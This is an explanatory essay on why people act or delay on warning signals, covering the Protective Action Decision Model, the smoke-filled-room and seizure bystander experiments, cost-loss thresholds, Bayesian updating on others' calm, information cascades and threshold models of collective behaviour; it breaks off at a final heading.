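# How institutional authority and social proof shape when people act on warning signals

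## What has to happen between a warning and an action?

Research on warning response covers what people do between the first evidence of a danger and the moment they protect themselves. Disaster sociologists, social psychologists, fire engineers and weather forecasters have all worked on it, mostly because people tend to act too late. A fire alarm can be more effective than smoke at getting people out of a building, even though smoke is far better evidence of fire. In a classic laboratory experiment, people who sat with calm companions mostly stayed in a room that was filling with smoke. Yet people regularly walk out of offices and hotels when a fire alarm sounds, although the alarm usually turns out to be false.

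A warning signal is any evidence of danger. In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) sort these signals by where they come from. Environmental cues are sights, smells or sounds of the hazard itself, such as smoke or the roar of a tornado. Social cues come from watching other people, such as neighbours packing a car before a hurricane or colleagues who keep typing. A warning in the narrow sense is a message that a source sends to a receiver through some channel.

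An alarm is a signal that someone built in advance to tell people that a set response is due, and it need not carry any explanation. In *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, Mileti and Sorensen (2015) distinguish the alert, a bare signal such as a siren, from the notification, a message with content. They write that the public generally does not remember what different siren patterns mean, except in workplaces, schools and other settings where people get intensive training.

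Social proof means taking what others do as evidence of what is true or right to do. Institutional authority is the recognised right of an office or body to tell people what to do. A fire officer in a burning hotel has this right, unlike the guests.

### The Protective Action Decision Model

Lindell and Perry built their model from studies of floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, chemical releases and nuclear plant accidents. The model describes a sequence of steps, any of which can fail.

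Before people can weigh a cue or message, they must be exposed to it, pay attention to it and comprehend it. Lindell and Perry regard these steps as largely automatic. Some warnings never reach people. Mountains along the Oregon coast block the official weather radio signal in many places, and in Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings went out on an English-language station while residents were listening to Spanish-language ones. Attention depends on what people expect, what else they are busy with and how intrusive the signal is. Comprehension fails when a message contains words like "millirem", or when the cue is ambiguous, as when the sea draws back before a tsunami. Ionising radiation gives no environmental cue, so people depend entirely on warning messages.

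The information that gets through shapes how people see the threat, the possible protective actions and the other parties involved. They judge the threat mainly by the personal impact they expect, such as death, injury, property damage, or disruption of work or school. They judge protective actions by things like how well each would work and how much money, time, effort and cooperation from others it would need. They also judge which authorities, scientists, news media, employers, neighbours and others are expert and trustworthy, and whose job it is to protect them.

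On this basis people work through five questions.

| Stage | Question to settle | What the answer produces |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | Belief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Motivation to act |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of options |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | A plan, vague or detailed |
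| Protective action implementation | Do I have to do it now? | Action or postponement |

Anyone who cannot answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no is likely to look for more information, if there seems to be time. They work out what is missing, decide where to get it, and decide whether they need it at once. They then take what they find back to the first question. Searching is useful, but it can delay action, since ambiguity can keep people repeating the process until the hazard arrives. Even people who have firmly decided to leave may be unable to if their household has no car or the children are still at school.

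According to Lindell and Perry, panic is rare, contrary to popular belief, and people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly with what they have.

Lindell and Perry remark that an extremely credible or powerful source might get immediate and unquestioning compliance with an evacuation order, even if the order explains neither why evacuation is necessary nor what else people could do. For other sources, the more stages of the sequence a message neglects, the more ambiguity remains and the longer recipients spend resolving it.

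To say what makes a source powerful, Lindell and Perry borrow six bases of power from the psychologists French and Raven:

- reward power, the ability to give something for compliance;
- coercive power, the ability to punish refusal;
- expert power, which rests on understanding how causes lead to effects;
- information power, which rests on knowing the current state of things;
- referent power, which comes from a sense of shared identity and is close to trust;
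- legitimate power, which comes from the rights and duties attached to a role.

Reward and coercion work only while someone keeps checking who complies. Authorities can rarely monitor a whole town, so they have to rely on expertise, information, trust and role. Institutional authority as defined above is closest to legitimate power, though a real fire officer usually has several of the six kinds of power at once.

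Mileti and Sorensen, who wrote for the US Army Corps of Engineers, doubt that the shortcut works often. They list blind obedience to emergency instructions as a myth of their field, except when the message gives a strong reason that makes sense to the public. Their evidence comes from community-wide disasters, where people hear officials over the radio and nobody watches how they respond. They disagree with Lindell and Perry less than it seems, because Lindell and Perry reserve the shortcut for extreme cases. For most warnings, authority helps, but people still need to be convinced.

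The model has an important gap on social influence. Disaster research has found that conformity with other people's behaviour can significantly influence evacuation, but Lindell and Perry acknowledge that no research within their framework had explicitly tested people's sense of what others expect of them. They also report that the few tests of the model's causal chains, such as the one from hazard experience through perceived risk to precautions, found weaker support than the model predicts. The model is therefore better read as a well-grounded list of what has to happen than as a proven account of how much each part contributes.

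Kuligowski (2009), in *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, applies a similar sequence to buildings, in which people perceive cues, interpret them, decide and then act, starting again with each new piece of information. She counts other people's inaction as a cue. Her review of earlier studies suggests that people are less likely to perceive a cue when others are on the floor. Once they are interpreting the event, they are more likely to see a risk if loved ones are present, and more likely to conclude that there is a fire if they see others acting as if there were one or hear from an official source. Frequent false alarms and a feeling of being safe in the building make that conclusion less likely. The review gives the direction of each influence but not its size, and Kuligowski found few studies that tied a particular interpretation to a particular action.

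Her finding on false alarms is hard to reconcile with Mileti and Sorensen, who call the "cry wolf" effect another myth, especially when officials explain why a predicted event did not happen. The settings may explain some of the difference. A false alarm about a dam is a rare public event that comes with an explanation, whereas an office alarm may go off several times a year without one.

### Milling

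Milling is the checking and conferring that people do between receiving a warning and acting on it. They phone relatives, turn on the news, look out of the window, ask a neighbour what she has heard and pass the warning on. The US National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of several decades of studies, divides this process into understanding the message, believing it, recognising that it applies to them, deciding what to do and searching for confirmation. According to the review, most people mill regardless of the type of hazard, the technology that delivers the warning or the source that sends it.

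Mileti and Sorensen offer a simple explanation for why the delay is so general. Most people go through the day believing that they are safe, and a warning contradicts that belief. At first they think it isn't happening to them. The contradiction then leads them to turn to other people, and together they form a new idea of the risk and what to do about it. This process doesn't depend on whether the news arrives by siren or by phone, which would explain why better technology has not eliminated the delay.

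Milling is only part of that delay. The National Academies also count the time families take to reunite, pack, fill the tank or secure the house. These tasks can overlap, since one person in a household can search for news while another packs. Lindell and Perry knew of no research that had measured how long the mental part of the delay lasts by itself.

Checking a warning delays action, but successful confirmation can raise the number of people who eventually follow the advice. People act more quickly when they see signs of the hazard, see others leaving, or have less time before impact.

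Officials can shorten milling by answering the likely questions in advance. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) compared mobile-phone alerts of different lengths and found that longer ones made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. This fits the model, since a longer message can answer more of the five questions at once. But the study measured what respondents intended to do, which is weaker evidence than what people do in a real emergency.

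Milling consists largely of turning to other people, so their reactions can influence the decision. Someone who looks round a room to find out whether the smoke matters may see only colleagues who seem unconcerned.

### How likely must a danger be before it is worth acting?

The Protective Action Decision Model describes how people decide. A separate line of work in meteorology gives a standard for when they should act. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922.

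Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, which comes to p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever C is less than p × L, or

p > C/L.

The threshold for acting depends on the person deciding, not on the forecast, so two people with the same information may rightly do different things. Richardson collects some real-world thresholds. For gritting winter roads it is 0.125, so a highway authority should send out the lorries once the chance of ice passes one in eight. The threshold is 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for protecting orchards.

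The threshold for fire is far lower. Suppose that leaving a building takes 5 minutes and, if the fire is real, avoids a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the expected loss L from staying in a real fire is about 210,000 minutes. The threshold is 5 divided by 210,000, or about 1 in 42,000.

This explains half the puzzle. Even if only one alarm in 500 signalled a real fire, the chance of fire would be more than eighty times the threshold. People who leave when an alarm sounds are therefore following the rule, even if the alarm is nearly always false.

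Staying in the smoke is harder to defend. Perhaps people fear looking foolish if they get up and the smoke turns out to be steam. If that embarrassment is as bad as losing 60 minutes, and people feel it even when the fire is real, then leaving is as bad as losing 65 minutes and the threshold rises to about 1 in 3,200. Smoke coming into a room surely makes a fire more likely than that. Even if the chance of death in a real fire is 0.1% rather than 1%, the threshold is only about 1 in 320.

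The calculation can also be done in reverse. If the smoke means a one in ten chance of fire, with the original 1% risk of death, staying makes sense only for someone who would give up about two weeks of life to avoid the embarrassment.

The simple rule leaves out a third choice for people in a smoky room, which is to wait a little and find out more. A short check can be sensible when a hazard develops slowly, but in a fire it has to be very short. Suppose again that there is a one in ten chance of fire, and that a minute's delay adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of death if the fire is real. Waiting that minute shortens expected life by about 2,100 minutes and can avoid at most the 65 minutes of trouble and embarrassment.

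Richardson describes other limits of the rule. It requires a number for every consequence, and it assumes a person who cares only about the average result over many occasions. Most people would rather not gamble with a catastrophe, and allowing for that favours leaving sooner. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, with a cost-loss ratio of one in ten. The best system in his example gives false warnings on 8% of the harmless days if the aim is to minimise average losses, and on 23% if the aim is to limit the rare very large losses.

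Mild embarrassment alone, then, cannot justify staying in the room. Either people care far more about looking foolish than about losing an hour, or the presence of others changes what they believe about the smoke. Those who stayed out of embarrassment should say afterwards that they suspected a fire but didn't want to make a fuss, while those whose beliefs changed should say they thought the smoke was harmless.

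## Why do people in a group sit still while a room fills with smoke?

Latané and Darley (1968) describe the smoke experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university. Each student first filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After he finished two pages, the experimenters began blowing white smoke through a small vent in the wall. They stopped when someone left to report it, or six minutes after the student first noticed it. By the end of the six minutes, it was hard to see across the room.

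Twenty-four students waited alone. Ten others each waited with two actors, who posed as fellow participants, glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Another 24 waited in eight groups of three, with no actors.

Three-quarters of the students who waited alone reported the smoke. Only one of the ten who sat with the actors did. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on the questionnaire. Someone reported the smoke in three of the eight three-person groups, or 38%.

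That 38% is not comparable with the other two figures. The 75% and the 10% give the chance that a given person acts, while the 38% gives the chance that someone in a group acts, and a group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each member had behaved as he would have done alone, a group would have failed to report only when all three members failed, so the chance of a report would have been

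1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.

If the three students in each group had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, about 98% of the groups should have reported it. The 38% rate is what we would expect if each student had only about a 15% chance of acting. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it. Even if the true rate for lone students were only 50%, seven out of eight groups should have reported the smoke.

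People also noticed the smoke more slowly in groups. Lone students typically saw it within about 5 seconds, but in groups about 20 seconds passed before anyone did, perhaps because people among strangers keep their eyes on their own work. This agrees with the studies Kuligowski reviewed. But this 15-second delay explains little of what happened over six minutes.

The students who hadn't reported the smoke told the interviewer they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog, put there to simulate a city, and two students from different groups suggested it was a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

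### Three explanations

Each student may have seen the other two writing and taken their calm as evidence that the smoke was probably nothing, which is social proof. If all three were uneasy but hid it, the result was pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately think one thing and wrongly believe that the others think otherwise.

They may instead have feared looking foolish, even if they suspected a fire.

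The people in the group may instead have felt less obliged to act because others could, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. A person alone in the room knows that nobody will report the smoke unless they do.

These explanations make different predictions, both about when company should matter and about what people should say afterwards.

| Explanation | Must the person see the others? | Must the others see the person? | What someone who stayed should say |
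|---|---|---|---|
| Reading calm as evidence | Yes | No | The smoke was harmless |
| Fear of looking foolish | No | Yes | It might have been a fire, but I didn't want to make a fuss |
| Diffusion of responsibility | No | No | It might have been a fire, but someone else could report it |

The interviews fit the first row. But the students also denied that the others had influenced them, and the difference between 75% and 10% shows that many were wrong about that. They may have been equally wrong about their reasons. In a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, Katja Grace points out that a person who does not want to seem scared might well talk himself into believing the smoke is steam. Fear of looking foolish would then change his beliefs as well as his actions, and an interview could not separate the two.

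Grace also describes a filmed rerun of the experiment, in which a woman who stayed in her seat said she had been looking for the slightest reaction from someone else before doing anything. It sounds as if she was using the others as evidence, but also as if she wanted permission to act.

### When bystanders cannot see one another

To isolate diffusion of responsibility, an experimenter has to let people know that others are present but stop them from watching each other. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, did this with a staged medical emergency. Most participants were female students at New York University. Each sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, and believed they were discussing personal problems with other students over an intercom. The experimenter had told them that he would not be listening and that only one microphone would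 be on at a time.

The other voices were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned with embarrassment that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. The participant could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. She could only stay in her room or leave to find someone.

Of the participants who thought they alone had heard the fit, 85% left to report it before the recording cut off, about two minutes after the victim began to speak. The figure was 62% for those who thought one other person was listening and 31% for those who thought four others were. Within the full six minutes, everyone who thought they were the only listener reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others.

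The two explanations that depend on sight cannot account for this, because participants could not see whether the other bystanders looked calm, and the other bystanders could not see them overreact. Participants might still have felt foolish in front of the assistant at the end of the corridor, but the assistant was there in every condition.

Their beliefs about the emergency don't explain the difference either. Many gasped or exclaimed when the fit began. When the experimenter came in after six minutes, those who had stayed often asked whether the victim was all right, and many had trembling hands and sweating palms. Darley and Latané concluded that these people were still torn over whether to help. Some may have doubted the emergency, since 20 of 65 participants ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake" on a checklist afterwards. But by then they knew the fit was fake, and the thoughts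 that people ticked did not differ noticeably with the number of listeners.

In one variation, Darley and Latané told five participants that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, after about a minute on average. This result is less consistent with the idea that people hold back because somebody else can deal with the problem, since they should then hold back most when that person is well qualified. However, five people are too few to prove much. Darley and Latané suggest that the listener's training made no difference because anyone can go and find the experimenter.

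Each person's reluctance does not necessarily leave the victim worse off, because more bystanders also means more chances of help. If P is the chance that one bystander acts and n is the number of bystanders, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

This formula assumes that people act independently, which is reasonable here because they could not observe each other. It gives the victim's chance of getting help by the time the recording cut off as 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra people almost exactly made up for each person being less likely to help. The victim did lose time, though, because within 45 seconds he had about a 50% chance of help from a lone bystander and none from a group of five.

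In the smoke experiment, the extra people did not make up for the drop in each student's chance of reporting. Groups of three reported the smoke far less often than students alone, which suggests that seeing and being seen discouraged reporting beyond the effect of diffusion of responsibility. But the numbers aren't enough to establish this. If diffusion lowered each student's chance of reporting the smoke in the same proportion as four unseen listeners lowered the chance of reporting the fit, his chance would fall from 75% to about 27%, and about five groups in eight would report the smoke. That makes a generous allowance for diffusion, since each student had only two companions. Three groups in eight reported the smoke, and chance could produce a difference of that size.

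The same two psychologists published a more direct test in 1976. They used cameras and television screens to control whether a participant could see another bystander, be seen by him, both or neither, while the experimenter appeared to get an electric shock. Knowing that someone else was there reduced helping a little. Seeing the other person reduced it further, as did being seen, and helping was rarest when each could see the other. All three explanations therefore seem to be partly right, and all three can operate at once in a smoky room.

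The smoke experiment also differs from most of this research because the danger threatened the participants themselves. Diffusion of responsibility can explain why students didn't report the smoke, since someone else could do that for them, but it can't explain why they stayed in the room and breathed it. The students' own explanation, that they had decided the smoke was harmless, must therefore be a large part of the answer.

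### What later studies found

Darley and Latané designed the seizure study after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when newspapers reported that 38 witnesses watched and none called the police. Later research has cast doubt on that story. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*, it is unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to raise the alarm.

The laboratory finding has held up much better. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which 48 of 56 comparisons found that people helped more often when alone than in groups. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups. If each person in a group of two had a 53% chance of helping and acted independently, at least one of them would help about 78% of the time, slightly more often than one person alone.

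*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (an effect size of −0.35). By a rough conversion, if 75% of people act when alone, an effect of this size would leave a little over 60% acting when others are present. The fall from 75% to 10% in the smoke experiment is more than five times as large on the same scale, so anyone who takes that experiment as typical will overestimate how much the presence of others reduces action.

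Part of the difference may come from the actors. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were actors told to do nothing or people present only virtually, like the voices on the intercom. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other. An actor who never reacts is more reliably calm than most people who notice smoke, and strangers have little idea what each other's expressions mean. However, the groups of three students included no actors, and they also did badly at reporting the smoke.

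Danger also weakened the effect. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes the clearest example, an earlier experiment by Fischer and other colleagues. The 86 participants believed they were watching a live video feed of men and women meeting for the first time in the next room. In the third meeting, the man became aggressive and then violent towards the woman. Some participants saw a scrawny man, and others saw a huge one. Half of the participants watched alone. The others watched with a companion, actually the researchers' assistant, who shrugged and mentioned not wanting to get involved.

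With the scrawny man, 50% of lone participants went to help, against 6% of those with a companion. With the huge man, the figures were 44% and 40%. Lone participants helped at similar rates in both cases, but having a companion made little difference when the man was huge.

Fischer and colleagues explain the pattern in the wider literature by saying that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. That fits the idea that people treat others' calm as evidence, because a companion's shrug can change someone's mind only if they have some doubt. It also fits the other two explanations, since embarrassment and the thought that somebody else might step in both matter less when a woman may be badly hurt. Smoke from a vent, like the scrawny man, is an ambiguous sign that people can explain away.

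Outside the laboratory, people often do step in. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about 91% of them, and help was more likely when more people were present.

The recordings measure the chance that at least one person acts. They are sometimes taken to refute the bystander effect, but that effect concerns each person's chance of acting. If sixteen people watch a fight and decide independently, each needs only about a 14% chance of intervening for the chance of help to reach 91%. The recordings also could not show what any of those people would have done alone. A street fight is loud, visible and plainly dangerous, so it is the kind of case in which Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of other people made the least difference.

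| Evidence | What it measures | Alone | In company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, with two passive actors | A given person acts | 75% | 10% |
| Smoke, groups of three students | Someone acts | 75% | 38% |
| Seizure, four other listeners, by the end of the fit | A given person acts | 85% | 31% |
| The same, calculated for five bystanders | Someone acts | 85% | 84% |
| Violent man, low danger | A given person acts | 50% | 6% |
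| Violent man, high danger | A given person acts | 44% | 40% |
| Street conflicts on camera | Someone acts | no comparison | 91% |

Other people can encourage action as well as suppress it, depending on who they are. Barleben and O'Mahony report experiments by Levine and Crowther in which participants watched footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to intervene when with other women and less likely when with men. Men were most willing when they were the only man among women. A later study of actual helping found the same pattern.

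People in a recent fire experiment tended to follow the crowd. In *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation*, Li and Liu (2025) put 162 people in a virtual library with 100 computer-controlled characters and two escape routes. An alarm sounded and participants saw an on-screen instruction to evacuate. When all the characters took the same route, about 70% of participants followed them. When the characters split 70 to 30, about 60% went with the majority.

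These figures measure how likely a person is to copy a route, but not whether that person would have left without the alarm. They are still relevant to the smoke because, once people are moving, the same attention to others that kept the students in their seats can lead newcomers to follow. But the participants knew they were in no danger and each repeated the task sixteen times, so the result is better evidence about how people choose a direction than about fear.

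### Do groups underreact, or do lone people overreact?

Grace objects to the usual reading of the smoke experiment, which assumes that the lone students got it right. The experiment shows that people in groups behaved differently from people alone, but not who misjudged the risk. Someone with one doubtful piece of evidence may be right to go and look for more, while someone who can also consult two other people's reactions, and finds them doubtful as well, may be right to stay put. She adds that there was no fire, so the groups who sat still were correct, and she thinks they deserve some credit.

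She also suggests that embarrassment could be useful, because some people are jumpier than others and a group may restrain those who would otherwise constantly check for fires. Groups are not always less worried than individuals, since people also talk of groups panicking.

Grace is right that a difference between two conditions can't by itself show which group of participants was mistaken. Her point about the missing fire is weaker, because whether a decision was sensible depends on what people knew when they made it. The experimenters had arranged for the smoke to be harmless whatever anyone did, so the lack of a fire doesn't show that sitting still was sensible.

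A better test compares the harm of leaving needlessly with the harm of staying in a fire. On the figures in the previous section, a person who dreads embarrassment as much as losing an hour should still leave if the chance of fire is above 1 in 3,200. Suppose a student on his own would put the chance at one in ten. His companions' calm should bring it below 1 in 3,200 only if they were about 350 times as likely to stay calm without a fire as with one. If two strangers would sit calmly through even one real fire in a hundred, their calm can be at most 100 times as likely without a fire, which is not enough to justify staying. The strangers also knew nothing about the smoke that he could not see for himself.

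The answer changes if the smoke wasn't very convincing. Some students said that it must be part of an experiment. If a student already put the chance of a real fire at one in a thousand, the others' calm would need to be only about three times as likely without a fire as with one to make staying defensible. Grace's objection is therefore strongest if the participants partly suspected that the smoke was staged. But students who were alone had the same grounds for suspicion, and three-quarters of them still made the short walk to report the smoke.

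Her own account of how groups respond is more hopeful than the usual one. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, someone gets up to look, and concern rises or fades as people compare impressions. On this view, being in a group delays people's response but doesn't prevent it. The timing in the smoke experiment gives her some support, since only one of the three reports from the groups came in the first four minutes, and a longer experiment might have produced more. In the seizure study, where people could not compare impressions, nobody who hadn't reported the fit within three minutes of its start ever did. Even if a group does eventually respond, a delay of four minutes could be dangerous in a real fire.

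Grace also questions whether fear of looking frightened is the problem. She thinks she would find it almost as hard to get up in front of a silent group if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Standing up may amount to asking the others to follow, and it is humiliating if they don't. Her evidence is mostly introspection, but the idea is plausible. If she is right, persuading people that caution is nothing to be ashamed of would solve only part of the problem. They would also need a way to leave without seeming to try to lead the group.

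Her objection does not easily apply to the seizure study. Those bystanders could not observe one another's reactions, so a group's better judgement cannot explain why they held back, and most of them seem to have believed that a man was in serious trouble. Whether they underreacted as a group depends on how soon he needed help. A group of five was about as likely as a lone bystander to have sent for help by the time his voice cut out, but no one in the groups of five did so in the first 45 seconds.

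## What does other people's calm tell you about a danger?

Someone who sees smoke and calm companions has two pieces of evidence about the same danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the weight that the companions' calm deserves. It is easiest to use with odds, in which a chance of one in ten becomes 1 to 9:

odds of fire after seeing their calm = odds of fire before × P(calm if fire) ÷ P(calm if no fire).

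Suppose the smoke alone makes the odds of a fire 1 to 9. A companion has just looked into the corridor and come back calm. If she would be calm 90% of the time without a fire and 30% of the time with one, her calm is three times as likely without a fire as with one, so the odds become 1 to 27, a chance of about 3.6%. If a second companion makes his own equally reliable check and is also calm, the odds become 1 to 81.

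But if he never looked and is calm only because she is, he would be just as calm with a fire in the corridor as without one, so his calm adds no evidence and the odds stay at 1 to 27. Most people are somewhere in between. If he copies her four times in five and otherwise checks for himself, his calm lowers the odds only slightly, to about 1 to 31.

So the number of calm people matters much less than the number who have checked. Six calm people who had each checked separately would bring the chance of fire below 1 in 3,200, the threshold given earlier for someone who dreads embarrassment, while sixty who had all copied the first person would leave it at 1 in 28.

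People may also hide their alarm. If alarmed companions look calm half the time, a calm face is only about one and a half times as likely without a fire as with one, instead of three times. A worried face is still seven times as likely with a fire as without one. Among people who tend to hide fear, one worried face should therefore count for much more than one calm face.

### How a group can copy its way to the wrong answer

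Copying can mislead a whole group even if every member reasons well. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Both models produce an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through the simplest version.

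Imagine hotel guests who each notice a faint smell and decide, one after another, whether to leave. Danger and safety are equally likely at the start, and a guest judging by smell alone is right two times in three. Guests can see what earlier guests did but not what they smelled. Each wants to make the right choice.

Ann chooses first, based on what she smells, so Bob can work out from her choice what she smelled. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

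| Ann's evidence | Bob's evidence | Probability | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Danger | 4/9 | Both leave |
| Danger | Safe | 2/9 | Both leave, or Ann leaves and Bob stays, with equal chances |
| Safe | Danger | 2/9 | Both stay, or Ann stays and Bob leaves, with equal chances |
| Safe | Safe | 1/9 | Both stay |

Altogether, they both leave with probability 5/9, both stay with probability 2/9 and split with probability 2/9.

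Carol comes third. If only one of Ann and Bob stayed, she knows that their evidence conflicted, so she relies only on what she smells, as Ann did. If both stayed, she reasons that this happens with probability 5/9 in a safe building and 2/9 in a dangerous one, so it favors safety by 2.5 to 1. What she smells is weaker evidence, at only 2 to 1, so she stays even if she smells danger.

The guests after Carol learn nothing from her choice, because she would have stayed whatever she smelled. They face the same decision as she did, and they stay too. The same thing happens in the other direction if Ann and Bob both leave. If they split, the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

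(2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

A guest who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, only slightly more often than one who watched the others. If eleven guests told each other what they had smelled and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 12% of the time. Adding more guests would reduce errors further if they shared what they had smelled, but not if they only watched each other. Even if two hundred people in a row have stayed, their behaviour is only 2.5-to-1 evidence that staying is safe.

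An expert can make this worse. Suppose Ann's nose is right 68% of the time and everyone else's is right about 67% of the time. Bob and everyone after him should then follow Ann even when their own evidence conflicts with hers, so the group relies on Ann's nose alone and is wrong 32% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still use similar orders. The junior judges have to vote before they know what the senior ones think.

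Cascades are also fragile. If a guest in the corridor says he smelled burning, and the others believe him, his evidence and Carol's together are worth 4 to 1. That outweighs the 2.5 to 1 from Ann and Bob, so Carol leaves. A long run of identical choices can look like overwhelming agreement even when one honest report would end the run.

You can learn little about how worried people are from seeing them stay, because someone who is almost sure there is no danger and someone who is nearly ready to leave both stay. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally don't form if people can adjust their actions finely to their beliefs, because each action then reveals something about the evidence behind it. A companion who frowns, opens a door or goes to look therefore tells the others more than one who stays seated.

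### Do people copy as the theory predicts?

The hotel example assumes that leaving a safe building is as bad as staying in a dangerous one, which is rarely true of fires. If people should leave whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 3,200, those who start out thinking the chance is 1 in 2 should all leave, whatever they smell. Among people who weigh the two mistakes properly, a cascade of staying can start only if the danger is so unlikely or so mild that leaving was barely worthwhile to begin with.

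The students who sat through the smoke experiment may have been asking only whether there was probably a fire. Someone who asks that will stay at any chance below one in two, even though it makes sense to leave at a much lower one. A little reassurance from other people can then be enough to keep them in their seat.

Unlike Ann, Bob and Carol, the students also did not have to decide in turn. They all began seated, and any of them could wait. A student who saw two others in their seats could not tell whether they had decided to stay or had not yet decided.

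Laboratory tests fit the theory better than the smoke experiment, because experimenters can control what each person knows. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt had students guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, then announced a guess to the others. Cascades formed in most rounds where earlier guesses gave later students good reason to ignore their own ball.

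People in such experiments nevertheless copy less than they should. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Weizsäcker pooled 13 of them. When the best choice was to follow others against their own evidence, players earned only 53% of the possible winnings, about as much as they would have by guessing at random. On average, they went against their own evidence only if the odds that it was misleading were above roughly 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

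Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which overconfident people follow their own evidence when they should copy others. This mistake can help everyone else, because the overconfident people's choices reveal what they saw and give those who decide later more evidence.

Oddly, people trust their own evidence too much in the urn experiments but apparently too little when they see smoke. Urn players know exactly how much evidence a ball provides, and nobody thinks less of them for guessing differently. People who see smoke have to interpret it while others watch. The urn experiments therefore suggest that copying others for information only partly explains why people stay in a smoky room, and that ambiguity or fear of looking foolish explains much of the rest.

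Copying causes serious mistakes outside the laboratory. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. They also cite an experiment in which professional traders in Chicago followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

### When one person can stop or start a movement

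People may also follow others because acting in a group is safer or less embarrassing than acting alone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before he does, which is the point at which the benefits to him of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has.

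His best-known example has 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The second joins because one person is rioting, the third because two are, and eventually all 100 take part.

Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

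If F(x) is the proportion of people whose thresholds are x or lower, and r is the proportion already acting, the proportion acting at the next step is F(r). The movement stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd this happens only when everyone is rioting, and in the second it happens when only one person is.

The model also applies to leaving a room. One of Granovetter's examples is a boring lecture that people sit through because too few others have left. Suppose three people in a smoky room would each leave as soon as one other person did. Nobody would leave, and an observer would conclude that all three were unconcerned, even though each was ready to follow the first person out. If one of them had a threshold of zero, and so would leave without waiting for anyone, all three would leave.

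Granovetter's result depends on people sticking exactly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people sometimes acted a little too early or too late. On average, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time. This was enough to remove most of the sensitivity to a single missing person, because somebody else usually acted early. Chance could even start a movement in a group with too few people willing to go first. These effects were much stronger in large groups, so they should do little to help three people in a room.

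Some experimental evidence suggests that one person can matter. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes research in which committed minorities tried to change the behaviour of a larger group. In one case, a minority that had won no converts succeeded after one more person joined it. A minority of 22% or 23% could be close to success yet appear to have no more effect than one of 10%. These groups were changing a social convention and faced no danger, so we can infer little from the 25% tipping point about when people will leave a building.

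### When everyone agrees but nobody knows it

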